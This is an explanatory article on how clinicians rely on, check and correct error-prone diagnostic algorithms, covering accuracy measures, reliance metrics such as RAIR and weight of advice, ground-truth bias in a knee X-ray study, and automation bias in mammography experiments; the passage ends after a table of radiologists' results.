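# How clinicians rely on, check and correct error-prone diagnostic algorithms

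## What diagnostic algorithms show a clinician and how they err

Diagnostic algorithms are computer programs that take in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a scanned tissue sample or blood results, and return information about which disease the patient may have. Most current ones are built with machine learning. Developers run a program over thousands of past cases, usually paired with the correct answer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit those answers, so developers don't have to write the rules for recognising a disease themselves. The finished tool rarely makes a diagnosis alone. It advises a physician, who can follow or disregard the advice and who signs the diagnosis either way.

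Radiologists have worked with a simpler kind of diagnostic algorithm, computer-aided detection, for about 30 years. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, engineers specified by hand the shapes, sizes and textures that these older systems searched for. A deep-learning system (a program built from many layers of simple computing units) instead works out its own features from the training images. This change let the tools do more, but it left radiologists with little or no insight into how a given tool reached its result.

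The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as that of a reviewer and "final filter" for machine output. The agency doubts that people always review such output as carefully and consistently as this role requires. How hard the review is depends a good deal on what the tool displays.

### The forms that advice takes

The simplest output is a mark on the image, such as a circle, box or coloured patch over a possible tumour. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, describes a tool for chest scans that detects lung nodules of 4 to 30 mm and reports their volume, diameter and texture. (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices in the United States.) Other tools flag the whole examination. Triage software from a2z Radiology AI (2026) picks out abdominal CT scans with a suspected urgent finding so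 that a radiologist can open them sooner, but the radiologist must still review all the images. The absence of a mark or flag is also advice, since a clinician who knows the tool is running will take it to mean that the tool found nothing.

Some algorithms give the clinician a risk score. The Qure.ai announcement also covers software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, gives a total score and places the patient in one of four risk groups. RTTNews' *FDA Clears AI Tool That Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) describes a newly cleared tool that uses an ordinary 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within three, four or five years. A radiologist can hardly check that estimate against the image, because the cancer may not exist yet.

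Some diagnostic algorithms propose an answer in the form of a category, such as a grade on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. Categories are easy to use but discard information, because a lesion that barely qualifies for a grade gets the same label as one that qualifies easily.

When a pathologist selects a region of a slide, a search tool retrieves similar images from past cases, with their diagnoses, for the pathologist to compare. The tool errs when it matches images by an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the stain.

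Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, give clinicians written answers. A physician can type in a patient's history and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. The software can also draft reports. For example, a2z Radiology AI has a product for CT scans that detects 182 findings and drafts text for a radiologist to review.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that the form of an algorithm's output matters because it affects how easily a clinician can check it. A clinician can quickly check a mark by looking at the marked spot, but checking a fluent written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided, so a physician may have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial in the review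 tested it directly.

### From image to signed report

In routine breast screening, a radiographer takes X-ray images of each breast, usually from two angles, and the images go to the hospital's digital archive, where the diagnostic software retrieves them. By the time a radiologist opens the examination, the software has typically given it an overall score and marked any suspicious regions. The radiologist may see these results at once or only after a first look. The radiologist compares the two breasts with each other and with earlier mammograms, considers the marks, and decides whether the woman can return to routine screening or should come back for more tests. The radiologist then records the decision in a signed report. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and one of several ways to divide the work is to have the software take over part of the second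 reading.

Suppose the radiologist recalls the patient, further imaging is inconclusive, and a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. The laboratory preserves the sample, embeds it in wax, cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, stains them pink and purple to make the cells visible, and mounts them on glass slides. The pathologist can examine a slide under an ordinary microscope, but image-analysis software can be used only if the laboratory scans it. The scan can contain billions of pixels, so the software generally divides it into small tiles, scores each tile and combines the scores into a result for the slide. It often adds a coloured overlay showing which areas contributed most to the result. The pathologist examines the image at different magnifications, may order further stains, and signs the report.

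When researchers check whether a radiologist or a tool read a mammogram correctly, they usually use the biopsy result as the reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as true. But that result is a pathologist's reading of a slide, and pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline tissue. For women who never have a biopsy, researchers have to wait and see whether a cancer appears later.

A few tools screen patients without a specialist checking the output. Sánchez cites a prospective trial of one such system for diabetic eye disease. In 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

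### False alarms and misses

Those two percentages are the standard measures of accuracy. A tool that either flags a patient or does not can flag someone without the disease, a *false positive*, or miss someone who has it, a *false negative*. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. A clinician cannot judge from these two figures alone how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease, because that also depends on *prevalence*, the share of the tested group who have it.

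A constructed example shows how much the reliability of a positive result depends on prevalence. Of 10,000 people screened, 60 have the disease (0.6%), and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 54 of the 60 sick people and misses 6. It also flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, or 497. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are sick, is therefore 54 out of 551, about 10%. Its *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged people who are healthy, is 9,443 out of 9,449, or 99.94%. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same tool produces 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so its positive predictive value rises to two in three.

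The balance between the two errors also depends on the *decision threshold*. Most tools compute a score for each case and raise a flag when the score passes this cut-off. Suppose that raising the cut-off in the screening example lowers sensitivity to 80% and lifts specificity to 98%. False alarms fall from 497 to 199, and the share of correct flags roughly doubles to 19%, but misses double from 6 to 12. No threshold removes both errors unless the tool's scores separate the sick from the healthy perfectly.

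False flags and misses feel very different to the radiologist. A radiologist reading 100 of these examinations sees five or six flags, and quite possibly all of them are false. Each false flag takes time, but the radiologist can often see immediately that it is wrong. A miss takes no time and looks exactly like the thousands of unflagged examinations in which there was nothing to find. Misses occur in about one in 1,575 unflagged cases, and the radiologist learns of them months or years later, if at all, when the patient returns with symptoms. Everyday experience therefore teaches radiologists that most flags are false and that unflagged examinations are safe to trust.

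Suppose a program checks 10,000 people, 60 of whom have a disease. Its flags are wrong about nine times in ten, and nearly everyone it doesn't flag is healthy, but both averages are misleading about the individual patient. A flag still raises the chance of disease from 0.6% to nearly 10%, a sixteenfold increase, which is ample reason to look again. Unflagged patients are almost all healthy mostly because the disease is rare, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.4% of these people. The program still misses one in ten of the 60 people who have the disease.

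A clinician also cannot judge a tool by how often its alarms are right, because that does not show how many cases it misses. Sánchez reports an independent evaluation, published in 2021, of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before any outside group examined it. Across 38,455 hospitalisations in ordinary care, 12% of its alerts were correct, a slightly higher share than for the invented screening tool. But its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, while the screening tool misses a tenth of cancers.

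The accuracy figures look better when a human reader has weighed the software's advice. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also summarises, randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using the tool achieved a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the trial's interim analysis, AI-supported reading led to the recall of 2.2% of women and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000, so more than a quarter of the recalled women had cancer.

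Experiments outside patient care usually include a higher proportion of errors than screening does, because researchers would otherwise need enormous numbers of cases to observe how readers respond to them. In one simulated mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. Such a study can show that wrong advice sways radiologists, but not how often this happens in ordinary practice.

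### Why the errors persist

More training data and better software reduce errors, but several causes of error depend on how well the tool suits the place where it is used. A learning program picks up any patterns that distinguish its training images, including some that come from the equipment. Brady and colleagues list differences in scanners and scanning protocols among the sources of bias, along with training data that do not represent the hospital's patients. Pathology slides also vary between laboratories, which use different chemicals, cut tissue to different thicknesses and have scanners that render colour differently. A pathologist adjusts easily to a slightly bluer slide, but software may not if its training data included none.

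An algorithm's accuracy can also drift after installation, when a hospital replaces a scanner, a laboratory switches supplier, or a clinic begins to serve an older population. For this reason, the radiology societies want hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before adopting it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Individual clinicians can't easily notice drift because they see the output one patient at a time.

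Rare conditions are hard for a diagnostic algorithm to learn because it has few examples of them, and missing them barely changes its overall accuracy figure. If one cancer in a hundred is of an unusual type and the algorithm misses every cancer of that type, its overall sensitivity drops by at most one percentage point. A test set of ordinary size may contain no such cases.

Other errors come from what developers told the program to predict. The best-known example is from care management, a field related to diagnosis. In a 2019 audit that Sánchez recounts, Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people at one US hospital to examine a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help. The developers had used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm failed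 to select many Black patients who needed the help. When the auditors substituted a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original algorithm predicted spending accurately, and no user could have spotted the flaw from its output. Diagnostic tools have a similar problem whenever the people who labelled their training images made systematic mistakes.

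Language models can err in a way that older tools could not, because they build an answer by producing likely next words, and a likely sentence about a patient can be false. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, describes these "hallucinations" as incorrect outputs that may appear authentic. An invented laboratory value or journal reference is written as confidently as a correct one, whereas a clinician can check a misplaced circle on an X-ray against the image beneath it. Sánchez cites an assessment of summaries of 184 diseases written by GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Clinical experts judged 56.0% of them good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models may well do better on the same task, but in September 2026 MedTech Dive still counted hallucinations among users' major concerns.

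### How far the tools are in use

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, the closest figure to an official count for 2026. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 on the agency's public list, 1,230 of them in radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company release about a peer-reviewed study by its founder, reports only nine pathology entries out of 1,430 up to the end of 2025. The founder, a radiologist, attributes radiology's lead partly to its existing infrastructure of digital images, common file formats and systems for delivering scans to the person who reads them.

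Authorisation is weak evidence that a device is used and not much better evidence that it benefits patients. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the devices were authorised through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, without new clinical trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every device authorised up to early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

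Written advice has mostly developed outside this system. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, the family of programs that includes language models, and FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate them. a2z Radiology AI's report-drafting tool is certified under EU device rules, but the company cannot sell it in the United States. Physicians can still consult chatbots that are not authorised as devices. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 17% of doctors surveyed in 2026 used AI for assistive diagnosis, while 39% used it for summaries of research and standards of care. The 17% figure may understate how often machine-written text bears on a diagnosis, because a doctor who looks up the standard of care for a suspected disease has probably already begun diagnosing it.

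## What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers distinguish *trust*, an attitude towards a tool, from *reliance*, which is what the clinician does with its advice. A radiologist may distrust a tool and still follow its advice, perhaps because nothing on the image contradicts it, or may think highly of the tool and overrule it on a particular patient. Reliance therefore has to be measured from clinicians' decisions, although a questionnaire can measure trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

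Reliance is usually defined as *appropriate* when the clinician accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. These are hard to count because a clinician who gives the same diagnosis as the tool may have reached it unaided. Most researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this method.

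In ordinary practice, clinicians seldom record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output, since its marks may already be on the screen when a radiologist opens the examination. The measurements of reliance in this section therefore come from experiments, few of which involve clinicians. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people.

### Eight possible outcomes

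In a constructed example, a clinician assesses 200 patients, each of whom either has a disease or does not. The clinician diagnoses each patient unaided, then sees the tool's advice and gives a final answer. The clinician's first answer is right in 150 cases. The tool is right in 135 of those and in 40 of the other 50. Each case falls into one of eight cells, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right.

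| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Label if only advice and final answer count | Label if the first answer counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 135 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
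| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | None |

The labels in the last column come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which leaves four cells unlabelled. In those cells the clinician and the tool agreed from the start, so nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the advice or kept the same opinion. The researchers also see an ethical difference between a clinician who makes a mistake because of the tool's advice and one who would have made it anyway.

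The choice of labels changes the results substantially. The tool is wrong in 25 of the 200 cases, and the clinician's final answer is also wrong in 16 of those 25. If first answers are ignored, the clinician appears to have accepted 64% of the wrong advice. But in 10 of those 16 cases, the clinician had already made the same mistake. The clinician's first answer was correct in 15 of the 25 cases, and the clinician switched to the tool's wrong answer in 6 of them, or 40%.

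Those six cases are *negative consultations*, in which a clinician gives up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Researchers sometimes divide them by all assisted cases, which here gives 3%. A reader who sees 3% in one paper and 40% in another could easily conclude that one group of clinicians was far more gullible, even though both figures can come from the same six decisions.

Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used labels that don't require a first answer and ten that used the labels of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a third scheme, in which a clinician who switches from a wrong answer to follow correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance.

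The four labelled cells also leave out some cases in which a diagnosis has more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In such a task, a participant could first choose influenza for a patient who has dengue fever and then receive the advice "cold", so that the participant and the tool disagree but are both wrong.

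### Measuring both kinds of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from the four labelled cells. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often the clinician adopts the tool's advice when the clinician was initially wrong and the tool was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often the clinician keeps their answer when they were initially right and the tool was wrong.

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance) = 28 / (28 + 12) = 70%

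RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%

Both rates run from 0 to 100%, and neither is very informative alone. A clinician who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero, while one who always follows the advice has the reverse. Comparing RAIR with 100% minus RSR, which is the share of correct answers the clinician gives up, helps show whether the clinician can tell good advice from bad. The clinician in the example switches to correct advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time, and so has some ability to tell them apart.

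That comparison casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that a high RSR showed people could recognise wrong advice. They asked lay people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice designed to be right for half of the 16 reviews. The 100 participants who received advice without explanations had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%. So they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, nearly as often as they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice. These results seem to fit people who rarely change their minds better than people who can recognise wrong advice. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw the advice and 53.9% afterwards.

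The only figures here from professionals show a similar pattern. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an average RAIR of 10.0% and an average RSR of 85.1% in a professional dermatology task. On average, participants abandoned a correct answer in about 15% of the cases where the tool was wrong, and accepted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they needed it. Non-experts in an art task changed their answers more readily, with a RAIR of 30.6% and an RSR of 66.6%. Misleading advice lowered performance by 7 percentage points in dermatology and by 17 in art. Different people did the two tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to professional training alone.

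RSR is also often based on few cases, because a case counts only when the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. In the example, 15 of the 200 cases count. If the clinician had resisted one more wrong suggestion, RSR would have risen from 60% to 67%. The 95% confidence interval around the 60% is roughly 36% to 80%. Real studies have the same problem. The self-reliance findings in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a dermatology study of advice with citations, are based on 48 decisions.

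### When the advice is a number

RAIR and RSR need answers that are either right or wrong. When a clinician estimates a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, researchers often measure how far the estimate moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A physician who first puts the risk at 20%, sees the tool's figure of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points between the two figures, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the physician's estimate did not change, and a weight of 1 means the physician adopted the tool's figure.

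The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. A physician who estimates 40% and sees the tool give the same figure may well feel reassured, but the measure doesn't capture that. When the two figures are close, the weight can be misleadingly large. If a physician starts at 39%, receives advice of 40% and ends at 42%, the weight is 3, although the estimate rose by only three points.

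Weights can also fall below 0, when an estimate moves away from the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers often clip such values to 0, and values above 1 to 1, which can distort the average. Suppose one physician has a weight of −0.5 and another has 0.5. Their average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.25, which makes it look as if the two moved toward the tool's advice on average.

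Some researchers use a normalised version that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the initial and final estimates by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this version loses the direction of the change. The table shows the effect for an initial estimate of 20% and advice of 40%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
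|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A physician who moves away from the advice and ends at 10% gets the same score as one who moves cautiously towards it and ends at 25%.

The weight a clinician should aim for is also unclear. If the clinician and the tool are equally accurate and make independent errors, it is sensible to average their estimates, giving the tool a weight of 0.5. If the tool's typical error is half the clinician's and the errors are still independent, the best weight rises to 0.8. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In a 2022 study, general practitioners assessing cancer risk with a tool moved further, with an average weight of about 0.54. More recently, pathologists estimating tumour-cell percentages in Rosbach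 and colleagues' own experiment gave the tool nearly as much influence as their first estimates. None of these averages shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because a clinician who moves halfway towards a bad estimate also has a weight of 0.5.

### Should a clinician simply follow the better tool?

In the example of 200 patients, the clinician alone is right in 150 cases (75%), the clinician with the tool in 172 (86%), and the tool alone in 175 (87.5%). The tool improves the clinician's accuracy, but a clinician who accepted its every recommendation would have diagnosed three more patients correctly.

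Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the tool together outperform both the person alone and the tool alone. The clinician in the example fails this test. The obedient clinician also fails, because they can only match the tool's performance. Their RSR is zero, which means that all of the tool's errors reach the patient.

Always following a tool's advice can be a reasonable strategy even though it sometimes leads to a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, from *strategy-graded* reliance, judged by whether the tool could be expected to do better than the person. The clinician and the tool disagree about 55 of the 200 patients, and the tool is right about 40 of them. If the clinician knows nothing more than that, following the tool every time is the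 best available strategy, although outcome grading would count 15 of those decisions as over-reliance. The paper favours grading the strategy, because nobody knows whether the advice is correct when they have to decide.

The argument for following a more accurate tool assumes that the tool is better on the kind of case at hand, that the clinician cannot recognise its errors, and that all errors are equally harmful.

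A clinician can have good reason to overrule a tool that is more accurate on average if the tool does badly on a particular group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 200 images came from a type of scanner that was missing from the training data. The tool is right about only 20 of these patients, but about 155 of the other 160. The clinician is right about three-quarters of each group, or 30 and 120 patients. A clinician who ignored the tool on the unfamiliar scanner and followed it otherwise would be right in 185 cases, or 92.5%, which is better than either would do alone. Following this rule doesn't require an ability to spot individual errors, but it does require evidence about where the tool fails, such as results from testing it on the hospital's own patients. A feeling that a patient is unusual is a much weaker reason to overrule the tool, because a clinician could have that feeling about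 almost anybody.

Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow a tool whose errors are random and undetectable. If the errors follow a pattern, they argue, people may be able to recognise some of them and should judge each case separately. The clinician in the example does this to some extent, rejecting 60% of the wrong suggestions and 30% of the correct ones. But the tool makes far more correct suggestions than wrong ones, so the clinician's 21 rejections include 12 correct suggestions and only 9 wrong ones. Overruling a tool on a yes-or-no question improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected suggestions are wrong. To match the tool's accuracy while still accepting 28 of the 40 correct suggestions, the clinician would have to reject 12 of the 15 wrong ones.

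The clinician might do better by overruling the tool more selectively. If the clinician overruled it only in the ten cases that seemed clearest, and was right in seven of them, 179 final answers would be correct, or 89.5%. RSR would drop from 60% to 47%, which is another reason not to treat a high RSR as a goal in itself.

Users may not notice a pattern in a tool's errors. Von Felten and colleagues gave lay participants advice from two versions of a tool, one balanced and one trained on data with too many dengue cases. The biased version disrupted participants' ability to judge when to rely on the advice, even though people might be expected to detect that kind of bias. Experience with the balanced version could improve this ability. An infectious-disease physician might have become suspicious sooner, but the objection to obeying a tool depends on people recognising its errors.

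*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates relying too little on a tool from relying on it in the wrong cases. It defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they choose the tool's answer when it differs from their own. The clinician in the example follows the tool in 34 of 55 disagreements, or 62%. An ideal clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would follow it in 40, or 73%, and would diagnose 190 patients correctly, 18 more than the clinician in the example.

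The shortfall has two parts. An ideal clinician who could follow the tool only 34 times would choose 34 correct suggestions and get 184 final answers right. So 6 of the 18 lost cases come from following the tool too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other 12 come from following it on the wrong patients, or *discrimination loss*. A clinician who always followed the tool would fall 15 short of the ideal, and all 15 would be reliance loss, this time from following it too often. In practice the achievable maximum would be below 190, because Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker has only the available information, and some errors can't be detected from it.

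Their framework also resolves a contradiction in the usual definitions. People who score worse with a tool than the tool scores alone seem to rely on it too little. In several experiments, however, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance. Both descriptions make sense if the main problem is discrimination between right and wrong advice. Telling people to trust the tool either more or less would not fix that problem.

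Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless recall equal weight. Suppose the 15 patients about whom the clinician was first right and the tool wrong all had cancer, while the 40 about whom the tool was right were healthy people whom the clinician first wanted to recall. Always following the tool would miss all 15 cancers and recall none of the healthy people. The clinician's actual decisions miss 6 cancers and recall 12 healthy people. They include three more errors but find nine more cancers, a trade that a screening programme would probably welcome. In the MASAI trial, radiologists recalled more than two healthy women for every cancer they found.

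The case for following the tool can also be stronger when its errors do less harm than the clinician's. If the tool's errors were false alarms and the clinician's were misses, the same 21 rejections would spare nine people a recall but lead to 12 missed cancers. A clinician therefore needs to know what kind of mistake the tool tends to make, and its overall accuracy does not show this.

Even with these objections, following the tool is a sensible default for a clinician who knows only that it is more accurate overall. Departing from this default requires a more specific reason, such as a known weakness in the tool, a visible error or a large difference in harm between the two mistakes.

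### When the correct answer is in doubt

Every figure in the example depends on the reference standard being right about all 200 patients, but experts sometimes disagree about a diagnosis. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much this matters by scoring the same decisions against two standards.

The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. Each student judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with a tool and once without, in randomly assigned order and 28 days apart. The researchers had enrolled 68 students, but 17 missed the second session. In the session with the tool, a student marked visible features, gave a first diagnosis, saw the tool's answer with a confidence score and a heatmap, and then gave a final diagnosis.

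The X-rays came from a public repository that labels each knee with a grade from 0 to 4. The researchers chose 25 knees with grade 0, which they treated as healthy, and 25 with grades 2 to 4, which they treated as diseased. They left out grade 1, the ambiguous grade. The tool's advice matched these labels for 35 images, but it missed eight diseased knees and raised seven false alarms. The researchers set this mix of right and wrong advice so that students would see enough wrong advice.

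For the second standard, a radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images without seeing the original labels, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. They gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1, meaning doubtful. Of the 25 knees the repository had labelled healthy, they judged only six to be clearly healthy and five to be diseased. The main analysis dropped the 23 doubtful images, and further analyses counted them either all as healthy or all as diseased.

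| Standard | Images | Odds ratio for a correct answer with the tool | Over-reliance, share of all assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 1.23 (p = 0.002) | 15.6% |
| Panel, doubtful images dropped | 27 | 1.16 (p = 0.178) | 7.8% |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 (p = 0.841) | 13.9% |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 (p = 0.271) | 20.9% |

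When answers were scored against the repository labels, the tool raised students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy on the 27 clear images, scored against the panel's grades, rose from 78.4% to 80.8%. That gain was not significant in the main analysis, though a secondary test found a small effect. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify. On those, the tool steered students towards the repository's answer, as expected of a tool that had learned from labels of the same kind.

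Over-reliance here means any final agreement with wrong advice, whatever the student first thought. It fell from 15.6% to 7.8% without any student changing a decision. Dropping the doubtful images brought it down to 11.4%, and relabelling five of the remaining images accounted for the rest of the fall. On three of those five, the tool had found disease and the panel agreed, so 101 decisions to accept the advice changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, the tool had found nothing, and 51 decisions to accept its advice changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

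The kind of over-reliance also depended on how the doubtful images were scored. When they were excluded, every remaining instance involved accepting a miss, because the tool had raised no false alarms on the six clearly healthy knees. When the doubtful images were counted as healthy, 247 of 354 instances involved accepting a false alarm. A hospital training its staff against over-reliance would therefore focus on misses under the first analysis and mainly on false alarms under the second.

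Counting only the correct answers that students gave up after seeing the tool's output gives a result that varies less between the two standards. Students made this change in 59 of 2,550 decisions (2.3%) when judged by the repository labels, and in 40 of 1,377 (2.9%) when judged by the panel's grades on the clear images. By this count, students were misled no less often under the panel's standard, even though the broader measure of over-reliance halved.

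The kind of student who appeared to use the algorithm well also depended on the labels used for scoring. More extraverted students were less accurate under the repository labels, but this association disappeared under the panel's grades, and the estimate changed sign. Baltay and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about personality from this, since they tested six traits in only 51 participants.

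The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth. Before their discussion, the three readers' agreement had a kappa of 0.18 on the five-point scale and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether a knee was healthy or diseased, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a knee arthritic. Experienced clinicians would probably have responded to the advice differently from teenagers, but researchers scoring their decisions would still have had to choose between the two sets of labels.

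## Accepting wrong advice

Counting negative consultations shows how often clinicians give up a right answer for a wrong one, but not why. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contradictory evidence. For example, software might circle a harmless loop in a brain artery as an aneurysm, a weak, bulging spot in the artery wall that can burst. A radiologist who can see that it is a loop but still reports a probable aneurysm is showing automation bias.

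Acting on a wrong output in this way is a *commission error*. The radiologist would make an *omission error* if they missed a real aneurysm because the software had not circled it. Not all writers use these terms the same way. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, for instance, applies "omission error" to a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis.

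Automation bias differs from *complacency*, in which someone checks a tool's output less carefully because they have come to expect it to be right. A complacent radiologist doesn't look closely at the circled vessel, whereas one with automation bias may look closely, see that it looks normal and still defer to the tool. The two often occur together, and either can cause an omission error.

A physician with no special respect for machines may also accept an algorithm's wrong diagnosis because it sounds plausible, and would have accepted it from a colleague or a textbook too. Accepting it is automation bias only if the advice was more persuasive because it came from a machine, which few experiments have tested.

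### From the cockpit to the electrocardiogram

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, reports that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent and made worse decisions when the automated guidance was imperfect. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argued that people given automated cues were less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they had.

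Medicine had a similar problem long before deep learning. Electrocardiogram machines record the heart's electrical activity, and they can also print a suggested diagnosis. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. These are among the few figures on wrong advice that come from patient care, but they don't show how many of the recordings the clinicians would have misread without the printout. Measuring that requires an experiment.

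### Wrong categories on mammograms

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

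RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the size of each group and reports that the most senior readers had more than 15 years of experience on average. The table shows the mean share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Experience | Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
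|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers rated between two and three correctly on average, and the very experienced readers five or six. Inexperienced readers were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would lead to unnecessary tests. Their mean bias score for such suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

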